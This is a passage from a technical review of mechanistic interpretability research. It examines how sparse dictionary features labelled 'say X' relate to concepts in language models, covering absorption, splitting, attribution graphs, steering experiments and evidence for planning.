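| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian, with the two scripts combined, about four times as often as an English paraphrase. That ratio exaggerates the problem, because Karne selected the features for being active in English and Russian, which favored those languages. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this bias. Since the meaning is identical, the gap of 1.35 must come from the way the text is written. Karne suggests that Cyrillic Serbian is rarer in the training data, which fits the order of the miss rates but is untested.

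The features did generalise considerably. Even at layer 53, they were active on about 65% of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences, but on only about 4% of unrelated sentences in the same script. A miss means that the feature was inactive at the last token, so it may still have been active earlier in the sentence.

Karne examined 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly fitted the texts that activated the feature most strongly. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In one case that looks like a real failure, a feature labelled "diseases and conditions" was inactive on the Serbian Latin version of a sentence about infectious diseases. A different feature, labelled "emergency preparedness", was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. It had been active on the English version,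 which has little to do with emergency preparedness, so its label was already wrong before translation.

The choice of labelling model can matter considerably in late layers. Karne used a classifier to discard labels about surface form, including labels about specific tokens, and labels that made no clear claim about content. At layer 53, the classifier discarded 45% of the labels written by Claude Sonnet and 30% of those written by Gemini Flash Lite for largely the same features. This comparison did not test "say X" labels directly.

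### A "say smile" feature that changes drawings

The Serbian labels made features sound more abstract than they were, but a "say X" label can make an abstract feature sound as if it only promotes a word. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which presents its results as preliminary, describes a "say smile" feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model. The feature promotes "smile" and is active on tokens that usually come before that word. It is also active in a face made of keyboard characters, just before the characters that form the mouth.

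The researchers then gave the model the code for a simple drawing of a smiling face and asked for a similar one. The code consisted of shapes and coordinates, with no comments to identify them. When they steered the feature negatively, the model drew a frown, and at intermediate strengths it drew a straight mouth. A feature that only promoted the token "smile" would probably not change the curve of a mouth, since the code for the curve is a list of numbers.

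The feature came from a middle layer, where translations share the most features, so the result may not extend to late output features with similar labels. Anthropic doesn't report whether steering random features could also turn the smile into a frown. But if the effect is specific to this feature, the label "say smile" describes only the feature's effect in prose.

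## Why training for sparsity favours token-specific features

The "say smile" feature did more than its label suggests, but many other features look as narrow as their labels. A feature's scope depends on the dictionary's training as well as on the model, so these narrow features are not enough to show that the model itself works word by word. Training penalizes activation, and a feature for one word can incur a smaller penalty than a general one, even if the model represents the general idea every time.

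### Why one merged feature costs less than two

Suppose a model has one direction, $c$, for "capital city" and another, $a$, for whatever is particular to Austin. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. When the text is about Austin, the model's activity is $c+a$. For any other capital it is $c$, leaving out what is particular to that city. A dictionary with two features can rebuild this activity perfectly in two ways:

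| Dictionary | Active on another capital | Active on Austin | Summed activation on Austin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate features | "capital city" at 1 | "capital city" at 1, "Austin" at 1 | 2 |
| Merged feature | "capital city" at 1 | "Austin, a capital city" at 1.41 | 1.41 |

The merged feature's decoder, $(c+a)/\sqrt{2}$, has length 1, so the feature must activate at $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, to rebuild $c+a$. Simple encoders can produce this pattern. An encoder of $\sqrt{2}\,a$ gives 1.41 on Austin and 0 on other capitals, while an encoder of $c-a$ gives 0 on Austin and 1 on the others.

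Both dictionaries reconstruct the activity perfectly, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty, which is 29% lower for the merged dictionary on Austin. This assumes that decoders have a fixed length. Otherwise training could shrink any activation by lengthening its decoder, which is why the cross-layer transcoder's penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder. A penalty that approximates the number of active features favours merging even more, because one feature is active instead of two.

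Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C²R* that merging the shared and specific parts into one feature lowers the sparsity penalty whenever both parts have positive strength. If the shared part has strength $z_1$ and the specific part $z_2$, the penalty is $z_1+z_2$ for separate features and $\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2}$ for a merged one. A TopK dictionary limits how many features can be active at once, so merging frees a place for another feature.

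The merged feature is active only on Austin, so someone who inspects it will probably label it "Austin", although it also adds the direction for capital cities. The "capital city" feature fails a cross-prompt test on Austin. In this example, the model represents "capital city" in all of these texts, so the failure is evidence against the feature's label but not against the model.

Merging helps less if Austin sometimes appears without the concept of a capital. In a text about Austin Butler, the merged feature would add $c$ by mistake and make the reconstruction worse. The effect should therefore be strongest where one concept always implies the other.

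Sparsity can also favour general features. *HiPACE* (2026) considers several related things that are active at once, such as apple, banana and pear. A single "fruit" feature needs less activation than one feature for each, but it loses what distinguishes them. In an idealised model, the general feature becomes cheaper once the weight of the sparsity penalty exceeds

$$\lambda_c=\alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}$$

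where $k$ is the number of related things active together and $\alpha$ is how far each differs from what they share. With $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two things and about 0.28 for ten. For only one thing there is no threshold, because replacing one specific feature with one general feature saves nothing. Just before a model writes a word, there is often one strong candidate, so specific features should do well there. A general feature such as "say a sport" makes more sense when several candidates are likely.

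### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting means that a general feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feature for punctuation breaks up into features for commas, periods and question marks, and none is left for punctuation in general. In feature absorption, the general feature survives but has gaps where more specific features have taken over its work, like the "capital city" feature that is silent on Austin. Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature still behaves as expected on most examples. (*HiPACE* uses "absorption" for the opposite outcome, in which the general feature displaces the specific ones.)

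Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, introduced the term and first reproduced the effect with artificial data. They combined four perpendicular directions, the first present in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When the four appeared independently, a dictionary with four features recovered them perfectly. Then they let the second direction appear only together with the first. The feature for the first direction stopped activating whenever the second was present, and the decoder of the second feature now contained both directions. The other two features did not change. At these frequencies, absorption lowers the average summed activation of the first two features from 0.30 to about 0.27.

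To test real models, they used spelling, because the right answer is known for every word. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters, such as "tartan" and "mirth", and ended with another word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model had to give. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the letter from the residual stream at that last word, and compared the probe with features from public sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B.

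One feature in layer 3 seems to mean "starts with S", but it is inactive on "short", where a feature for that word and its variants is active instead. The "short" feature's decoder points only weakly in the probe's direction for S, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the "starts with S" feature's. But the "short" feature is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off sharply lowered the logit of S relative to the other letters. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the direction for S from the feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. A feature that would normally be labelled "short" was therefore also giving the rest of the model the information that the word starts with S.

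### How common absorption is, and whether newer dictionaries reduce it

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The sparsest dictionaries tended to have first-letter features that were rarely active on words with the wrong letter but failed to activate on many words with the right one. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. It also stops at layer 17 of 26, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt. Most "say X" features are in later layers, so these results don't measure how often absorption affects them.

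SAEBench, a public set of tests for sparse dictionaries, has a version of the absorption measure that doesn't require switching features off. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that this version calculates how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction, which makes results more consistent across layers. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) concludes from SAEBench results that dictionaries with few active features still have high absorption.

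Much of this evidence concerns first letters. Even *Tree SAE* (2026), which is designed to learn hierarchies of features, tests for absorption with the first-letter task. Spelling is an extreme case because a word like "short" always starts with S, while few words always carry the same broader meaning. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts, which is closer to what the claim about concepts requires.

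The evidence is less clear for transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that splitting and absorption do not appear in their transcoders by default, although some changes to training can cause them. This is surprising because the sparsity argument doesn't depend on whether a dictionary rebuilds its input or the output of an MLP.

Several newer designs are meant to remove the incentive to merge. A Matryoshka dictionary trains nested sets of features, and the smaller sets have to rebuild the activity on their own. If "capital city" is in a small set and "Austin" is not, "capital city" has to be active on Austin. OrtSAE penalises decoders that point in similar directions. In the Austin example, it would penalise the merged decoder, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "capital city", but not the separate decoders, whose similarity is 0.

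Jin and colleagues add a penalty that considers many texts at once. For each feature, it takes the square root of the sum of its squared activations, and then adds up the results:

$$\sum_i\sqrt{\sum_x f_i(x)^2}$$

For 20 texts about other capitals and 5 about Austin, the ordinary penalty is 30 with separate features and 27.1 with merging, so it favours merging. The new penalty is 7.24 with separate features and 7.63 with merging, so it favours keeping them separate. The method applies the new penalty only to features with similar decoders, because applying it to all features would merge unrelated ones.

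Jin and colleagues report that their method reduces splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction. Their mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 cases of absorption they checked. In their own assessment of competing methods, Matryoshka dictionaries also reduce both problems, though with somewhat worse reconstruction, and OrtSAE reduces absorption. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), studies with artificial data generally find that ordinary dictionaries recover the true features in favourable conditions, but fail by absorption and splitting when there is a hierarchy.

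### Number shapes, rhymes and "greater than"

Some odd features in attribution graphs may have the same cause. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode discuss three cases in an August 2025 review.

Researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead show lookup features for particular combinations of digits. The review attributes this difference to training, which rewards a dictionary for preserving information but not shape, so a transcoder can "shatter" the helix into separate pieces.

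A simplified example shows why training for sparsity would favour token-specific features. Suppose the ten possible last digits of a number are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1. A dictionary could represent each point's coordinates with four features, for right, left, up and down. The summed activation would average about 1.26, and two features would be active for eight of the ten digits. With a separate feature for each digit, the summed activation is 1 and only one feature is active. The second dictionary is sparser, but its list of ten features doesn't show that 3 is next to 4.

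The second case is rhyme. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models appear to use features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features dedicated to the "-ent" rhyme. The review leaves open whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split a single rhyme feature. If the model combines rough rules, a "say a word ending in -en" feature describes a real step in its computation. Otherwise, it is a fragment of a more general rhyme feature.

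The third case comes from Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small. On the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work by Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones across a wide range of starting years. Many of the transcoder's features are much narrower or don't respond to the starting year in the same way:

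| Feature | Starting years for which it affects the output | What it promotes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | numbers from about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | only 11 | numbers around 11 |
| 425104 | no clear dependence | large numbers, especially above 60 |

Goodfire suggests that other starting years would activate other narrow features like 461858. The joint review considers this narrowness a likely consequence of how training rewards sparse transcoders. The contrast with the neurons supports this explanation, since the neurons are part of the model itself. However, part of the difference may come from selection. Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts, whereas Goodfire chose its features from a graph for one prompt, and features chosen because they matter for 1711 are more likely to be specific to 11.

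These features also look less narrow in ordinary text. Feature 349410 is most active just before numbers under 30 in timestamps, forum posts and technical documents, and the numbers earlier in these texts are not always 11. Another feature is most active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", and Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites. It also promotes even numbers after an odd starting year, so from this prompt alone it could be labelled "say an even number". Testing a feature only on similar prompts can therefore make it seem more token-specific than it is.

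### Comparing features with the model's own neurons

If a feature's narrow scope comes from training for sparsity, the model's own neurons may not divide the computation in the same way. This is one reason the October 2026 comparison by Shabalin and Piotrowski is useful. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and compared them with transcoders.

Some of their evidence suggests that many features are products of the transcoder's training. They trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma-3-4B that differed only in their random starting values, and looked for features in each pair whose encoders and decoders closely matched. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a match. With a million, only about 22,000 did, which is close to the number of neurons in the layer if positive and negative activations count separately (20,480). Between 48% and 78% of the matched features closely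 resembled a single neuron. A feature that disappears when the dictionary is retrained is weak evidence for a concept in the model, however clear its label. The matching criterion is strict, though, and would miss an idea that two dictionaries divided between different sets of features.

They also measured how well a transcoder reproduces an MLP's response to small changes in its input. The neuron-like features alone matched this response about as well as the whole transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3. The remaining features reached only about 0.05.

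When the sparsified neurons replaced the MLPs, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, even though the neurons reconstructed the MLP output less accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. But the neurons did better only with an added linear map trained partly to match the original predictions, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Similar training can also help transcoders. In Lindsey and colleagues' joint review, it reduced the gap in predictions for a GPT-2 transcoder from 0.33 to 0.20 and left reconstruction almost unchanged.

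The arithmetic results have a similar complication. In a Llama model, 63 features that resemble known addition neurons and 24 less similar ones write to the part of the activity used for addition. Removing the first group lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, while removing the second had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the second group's features artifacts of incomplete training, but removing both groups lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the second group seems to matter once the first is gone. The features in the first group are active on much the same sums as the neurons they resemble, so a transcoder does not always break up the geometry. In the second group, only 10 of the 24 features are active on the addition prompts, and none of these closely matches a single neuron.

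Transcoders detect particular pairs of words better than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security" and "public health", and for each chose the single feature or neuron in the first six layers that best detected it. They then checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase.

| Model and dictionary | Transcoder features | Neurons |
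| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B, public transcoder | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Matryoshka TopK transcoder | 21.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, plain TopK transcoder | 2.6% | 0.6% |

A classifier that used eight neurons could detect the phrases almost perfectly, so the information about them is spread over several neurons. Classifiers could detect the phrases about equally well from either of the two Qwen transcoders, yet one transcoder had far more features dedicated to the phrases. Whether a phrase gets its own feature therefore depends strongly on how the dictionary was trained, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model itself represents such features.

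The strongest case for the transcoder is a small study of the word "red". Gemma-3-4B saw a prompt asking for the translation of "Красное", Russian for "red", and predicted "red". Three neurons in layer 22 responded to the Russian word, and none was specific to the colour:

- One is active on "red" and "transparent".
- One is active on words for various colours and on "color" itself.
- One is active on "red", "ted" and "teddy", which look or sound alike.

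A public transcoder mostly copied these neurons, including the mixture of "red" and "transparent". But one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's own transcoders had features whose strongest activations were all on "red". Combinations of four neurons approximated the decoders of two of these features with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78, compared with 0.73 and 0.58 for the best single neuron. Here the narrower features are also clearer, because they separate redness from transparency and from words that only sound like "red".

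These features respond to more than the English word, since they were active on a prompt that contains only its Russian translation. Someone who labelled them from their strongest activations would take them for detectors of the English word. The evidence covers one word in one model, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call it preliminary.

### What grouping into supernodes repairs

Grouping features into supernodes can undo some splitting. If a dictionary has separate features for "Digital" in different contexts, or for "say Austin" in different kinds of sentence, an analyst can combine them and trace their joint effect through the graph. The group may match something in the model better than any single feature in it.

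Absorption is harder to repair because grouping features cannot separate what a single decoder vector combines. The merged Austin feature belongs with both the city features and the capital features, so an analyst who assigns it to one group hides its contribution to the other. A graph could then seem to show that the model reached "Austin" without using the idea of a capital city, even though the "Austin" group also represented that idea.

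The analyst also has to decide what counts as a similar role. Grouping by promoted tokens would put "_6 + _9" together with "sum ends in 5" and hide the difference between an intermediate step and its result. In the rhyme example, someone who expects a concept of "-ent" rhymes could group all the ending features under that name, while someone who expects rough rules could keep the same features in the same graph apart. Goodfire calls grouping similar features a manual step and leaves it out, and Lindsey and colleagues' joint review lists making it more systematic as an open problem. Automatic methods like that of Birardi and Paulo group features consistently, but somebody still has to choose the rules and thresholds.

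One safeguard is to choose the group of features using one prompt and test the same group on others. A group for "-ent" rhymes should also be active when a prompt requires a rhyme for "tent". If the "-en" features in the group are just as active when a prompt requires a rhyme for "pen", they probably have a more general role and aren't specific to "-ent".

### Averaging over a whole turn

The same narrowness makes it hard to use features to study a model's behaviour. In its June 2026 research update, Anthropic says that many features track "syntax or the specific tokens used to articulate a decision". A researcher who wants to know what a model decided may mostly find features for the words it used to express the decision.

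The update presents early results from an alternative, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder. This method averages the residual stream over all tokens in one turn of a conversation (everything the user or the assistant says before the other replies) and trains a dictionary on the averages. This reduces the weight of individual words. In a turn of 30 tokens, activity of strength 1 on a single token adds about 0.03 to the average, while activity of strength 0.2 on every token adds 0.2.

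In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. The most active features of an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Both dictionaries came from the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

A language model then compared the two kinds of dictionary on a set of turns, and 77% of the time it preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often identify particular words in the turn. Averaging also removes information about when a feature was active, so researchers can't use turn-averaged features to test whether the model anticipates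 a word. Because the dictionary still limits how many features can be active, a general property of a turn could be absorbed into a more specific one, as "capital city" was absorbed into "Austin".

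## What steering and ablation can establish

Steering changes a feature's activation by hand, and ablation switches the feature off. Researchers can measure the effects of adding a feature's decoder to a model's activity or taking it away, however the dictionary's training affected the feature's boundaries. Most of these experiments confirm only that a feature promotes a token. A few show more, because changing the feature also changes other parts of the output in ways that fit what the token means.

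### Why strong steering nearly always produces the word

Steering adds a multiple of the decoder, $\varepsilon d$, to the residual stream. In a late layer, where little processing follows, this changes the logits almost directly. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the added vector outweighs everything else in the residual stream, and the model writes whichever token comes first in the feature's direct ranking. The weights therefore already imply that strong steering with a late feature whose decoder points at "Austin" will make the model write "Austin". Strong steering with a random vector would also make the model repeat the token at the top of that vector's ranking, although the vector represents nothing.

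The experiment therefore supports only the promotion claim. Arad and colleagues' output scores measure success on this kind of test. Ablation at least tests the feature at its natural strength, but a drop in the logit of "Austin" is still only evidence that the feature promotes that token.

A stronger test is whether manipulating a feature causes changes that the decoder's list of tokens doesn't predict, as when the "say smile" feature bent the mouth in a drawing. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts a definition by Freiesleben that includes a similar requirement. Part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept in the input, and if manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction. In one of the paper's examples, taken from earlier work by Anthropic, researchers set a "transit infrastructure"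 feature to five times its maximum, and the model's advice on getting to a nearby grocery store changed from walking to walking across the bridge. The bridge fits the feature's label, and the advice still answers the question.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known case comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph of Lindsey and colleagues, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, as one would expect if the two cities often appeared together in the training data.

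Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. They had chosen and labeled the groups beforehand. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital.

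These results show that the two branches are largely separate, but they don't show how much the model relies on the Texas step. The shortcut also starts from Dallas, so suppressing "Dallas" weakens both routes. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed the Texas step alone. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model answered "Sacramento". If the answer had come only from the shortcut, replacing one state with another should not have changed it.

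The swap is evidence that the Texas features represent the state. Later features combine them with the request for a capital, and replacing them with another state's features leads to that state's capital. The prompt doesn't contain the word "Texas", and the next word isn't "Texas", so these features are neither detecting the word in the text nor preparing the answer. They may well promote "Texas" too, but that would not explain why the model says "Austin".

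The same experiments show much less about "Say Austin". It weakens when either of its inputs weakens, and the measured effect is that the model stops writing "Austin". A feature that only promotes a token would behave the same way. The evidence about "Say a capital" is similarly limited, since suppressing it removes capitals from the answer, which fits a feature for a category of output.

Even for Texas, the evidence covers only the relation between a state and its capital. A concept of Texas should also affect answers about the state's largest city or its neighbours, which researchers could test by making the same swap with different questions. Lindsey and colleagues did vary the replacement for Texas, and found that features for things other than US states needed a stronger push to change the answer. They take this to suggest that these features fit the circuit less naturally.

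### The same swap in Gemma-2-2B

The circuit also appears in a much smaller open model. In *circuit-tracer*, a paper on a software library for drawing attribution graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) found Texas features in Gemma-2-2B and repeated the swap. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 at the word "Dallas" and set the California features to 10 times their original value. The table shows the tokens that were in the top five before or after the swap, except "not" and "the".

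| Next token | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Texas | 4.1% | below 4.1% |
| Fort | 3.6% | below 4.1% |
| Sacramento | below 3.6% | 30.3% |
| San | below 3.6% | 11.2% |

Before the swap, "Austin" was at least 12 times as likely as "Sacramento". Afterwards, "Sacramento" was about 3.5 times as likely as "Austin", so the difference between their logits moved by at least 3.7. "San" is probably the start of San Francisco or another Californian city, but it could also be the start of San Antonio, which is in Texas.

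The chart of these probabilities uses a reworded prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", and the new word order strengthens the case for a concept. A model's activity at one word depends only on the text up to that word, so the Texas features at "Dallas" cannot depend on "capital", which comes later. They therefore cannot be part of an answer to a question about capitals, and must carry something that later tokens can use to answer it.

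The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues found shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin in Gemma too. These paths may account for some of the 8.7% that remains on "Austin" after the swap, though a swap that only partly removed "Texas" would leave a similar amount.

Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, tested each step of the Gemma circuit separately. The model answered "Texas" when "capital" was suppressed and "Albany", the capital of New York, when "Texas" was suppressed. The first answer is still the right state and the second is still a state capital, so each fits the part of the question left intact. Lin calls this strong evidence for the circuit but not proof.

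Hanna and colleagues also checked effects beyond the next token. On a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, they suppressed features for Spanish throughout the text, and the model continued in English about basketball and the Boston Celtics. Promoting a single word can't explain this result, because the language changed while the topic stayed the same.

### Rabbits at the end of a line

In the Dallas prompt, the answer comes immediately, so "say Austin" can't affect any words before it. In a rhyming poem, a "say X" feature for the rhyme word could affect the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

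They expected to find that the model chose its rhyme only on reaching the end of the line. Instead, the graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line:

1. Features on the last word of the first line, "it", activate features for rhyming with that sound.
2. These activate features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break.
3. The "rabbit" features at the line break feed "say rabbit" features at the last token before the rhyme.
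4. The "say rabbit" features promote "rabbit".

The "rabbit" features and the "say rabbit" features both raise the probability of "rabbit", so testing only the final word could not distinguish them. The "rabbit" features also affect earlier words in the line. In a graph for the word "like", they are active at the line break and promote features for comparisons. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, the transition in the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". The "say rabbit" features cannot have this effect because they become active only after the words before the rhyme have been written.

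The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, trying this at each token in turn. It affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, so it is not specific to planning. A "say green" label would leave out this information about which inputs activate the feature.

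They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. If every poem was tested with both words, that is 35 lines out of 50. Few lines about moonlight or rain would end in "rabbit" by chance, so the features cause the ending.

The published examples also give some evidence about meaning. In a poem about books, adding "rabbit" produced a line about stories that "make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". Hopping suits the animal, and the model wrote it before the word "rabbit". In a poem about rain, the result was "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which is listed among the successes even though it doesn't end in "rabbit". If the feature were tied to the token, this kind of failure should be less common than others, because "hare" shares the meaning of "rabbit" but not its spelling. One line is weak evidence,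 though, and Lindsey and colleagues chose which examples to print.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems studied. The dictionary may lack features for the planned words in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

### Two conditions for planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* turns the poem experiment into a definition. A model plans for a word or concept $t$ if it has a representation of $t$ that meets two conditions:

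- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write $t$ at least two tokens later.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write a context that prepares for $t$.

The study requires causal evidence because a classifier can predict a model's later outputs from its activity even when the model isn't planning. For example, if a model always continues the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, a classifier can read the future numbers from its activity. Showing that a representation causes a later word isn't enough to establish backward planning either. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent Austin as early as "Texas", and removing that representation might prevent "Austin". This would count as backward planning only if the representation also caused the word "is", which the model could predict without knowing the capital.

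Forward planning is thus promotion at a distance. Backward planning needs an effect on words other than $t$, so it comes closer to the stronger test. How close depends on what those other words require. The study's three main tasks each have a small word that must agree with a later one, and they require different kinds of information:

| Prompt | Small word | Planned word | What decides the small word |
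| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | the first sound of the planned word |
| There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | the number |
| El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo ("octopus") | the gender of the Spanish noun |

A bookkeeper also handles financial records, but "bookkeeper" takes "a". Success with "an" therefore shows that the model represents the word "accountant", or at least its opening sound, before producing it. It doesn't show that the feature represents what accountants do. By contrast, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on whether there is one dog, which is part of the meaning.

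The study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All got at least 80% of the "a" cases right. Only the largest reached 80% for "an", and the two smallest always chose "a". In the dog task, smaller models could work out the number and still produce "there are 1 dog", so arithmetic was not the obstacle.

The study automatically selected as planning features those that were active at the end of the prompt and either promoted the planned word (or its beginning) or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most strongly. This rule would accept both a "say accountant" feature and a feature that responds to the word "accountant". The results below are therefore about a mixed group, and a successful intervention doesn't show which kind of feature was responsible.

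Switching the group off made the models less likely to choose "an" where they had been right. Raising it to five times its normal activation made them much more likely to choose "an" where they had been wrong. These changes had almost no effect on "a", perhaps because models choose the more common article by default. Amplifying random features didn't help, although switching random ones off sometimes hurt performance.

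The study tested whether an "accountant" feature also promotes "an" directly, which would be ordinary promotion. It froze all the other features so that only the direct effect remained. Ablation then did less damage, and amplification hurt about as often as it helped, so most of the effect must pass through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". The same control would show whether the California features in the Dallas swap push "Sacramento" directly.

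In another, less favourable check, steering with the planning features often made the models write the planned word but seldom made them write the article before it. Again, it was easier to promote a word than to produce a context that fit it.

### Where planning did not appear

The study used couplets to test longer plans. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model wrote 985 opening lines, and the smaller models completed them. The best rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. Their graphs look different from Claude's. The models start the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, they attend back to the end of the first and retrieve features for the required sound.

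The researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for another rhyme. In the larger models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the condition for forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original and the steered second lines and had the model, still steered, complete each. If the model had chosen the earlier words in the steered line to suit the new rhyme, it should have found that rhyme more easily there. It did about equally well with either line, so the words between the two rhymes had changed without making the new rhyme easier to reach.

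In a small minority of couplets, however, the study found a "say X" feature that was active before X was due. A "say night" feature, for instance, was active before the whole phrase "in the night". Steering with such features on the openings of 100 children's stories often produced the word, and larger models sometimes built a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". Few outputs met every requirement, and the results depended on the strength of steering. Still, a "say X" feature can affect the words that lead up to X. The "say Austin" and last-token "say rabbit" features have not been tested for this effect.

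Planning several words ahead was rare even in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, so researchers shouldn't assume a "say X" feature is a plan without testing it. This finding doesn't contradict the results for Claude, a different model with a different kind of dictionary.

### Effects that the method fixes in advance

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is guaranteed. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researcher has to choose a layer up to which the change applies. Lindsey and colleagues use constrained patching, which holds the model's activity at its changed values up to that layer, so no later response to the change can develop there. Any feature in those layers must then respond as the direct edges in the graph predict. If "say Austin" weakened there when "Texas" was weakened, the result would confirm the graph's arithmetic without providing evidence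 about the model.

After the chosen layer, the model runs without constraint, so the prediction can fail. The graph may have missed a stronger mechanism, or it may show a chain of several steps that doesn't exist in the model. Ameisen and colleagues explain that this can happen even when a graph reproduces the output perfectly, because the graph describes a substitute that was corrected to match the model on one prompt. The substitute and the model can still respond differently to a change.

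For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to effects on the model's output. The answer "Sacramento" is better evidence than any percentage drop in the activation of "say Austin". In Gemma, the constrained range covered layers 16 to 21 of 26, so only the last few layers could respond, but the answer still depended on them.

### Unnatural strengths

Nearly all of these experiments push features well outside their normal range. The Gemma swap used factors of −4 and 10, the couplets used −3 and 7, and Birardi and Paulo's entity swaps amplified features even more. The dictionary doesn't allow negative activations, so they never occur in ordinary text. Setting "Texas" to −4 times its value therefore removes Texas and also pushes the model's activity in the opposite direction, towards a state that later layers may never have received as input.

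Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that swapping opposites for synonyms needed an unnatural strength, and they report the strength at which the answer changed. This is more useful than reporting only one strength that worked, because a feature that needs ten times its normal activation to change an answer may have contributed little to the original one.

In January 2026, Ronge and colleagues stress-tested Anthropic's main results by trying to repeat them with public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They succeeded with basic feature extraction and steering, but steering was sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart. They conclude that current methods often lack the reliability that safety work requires.

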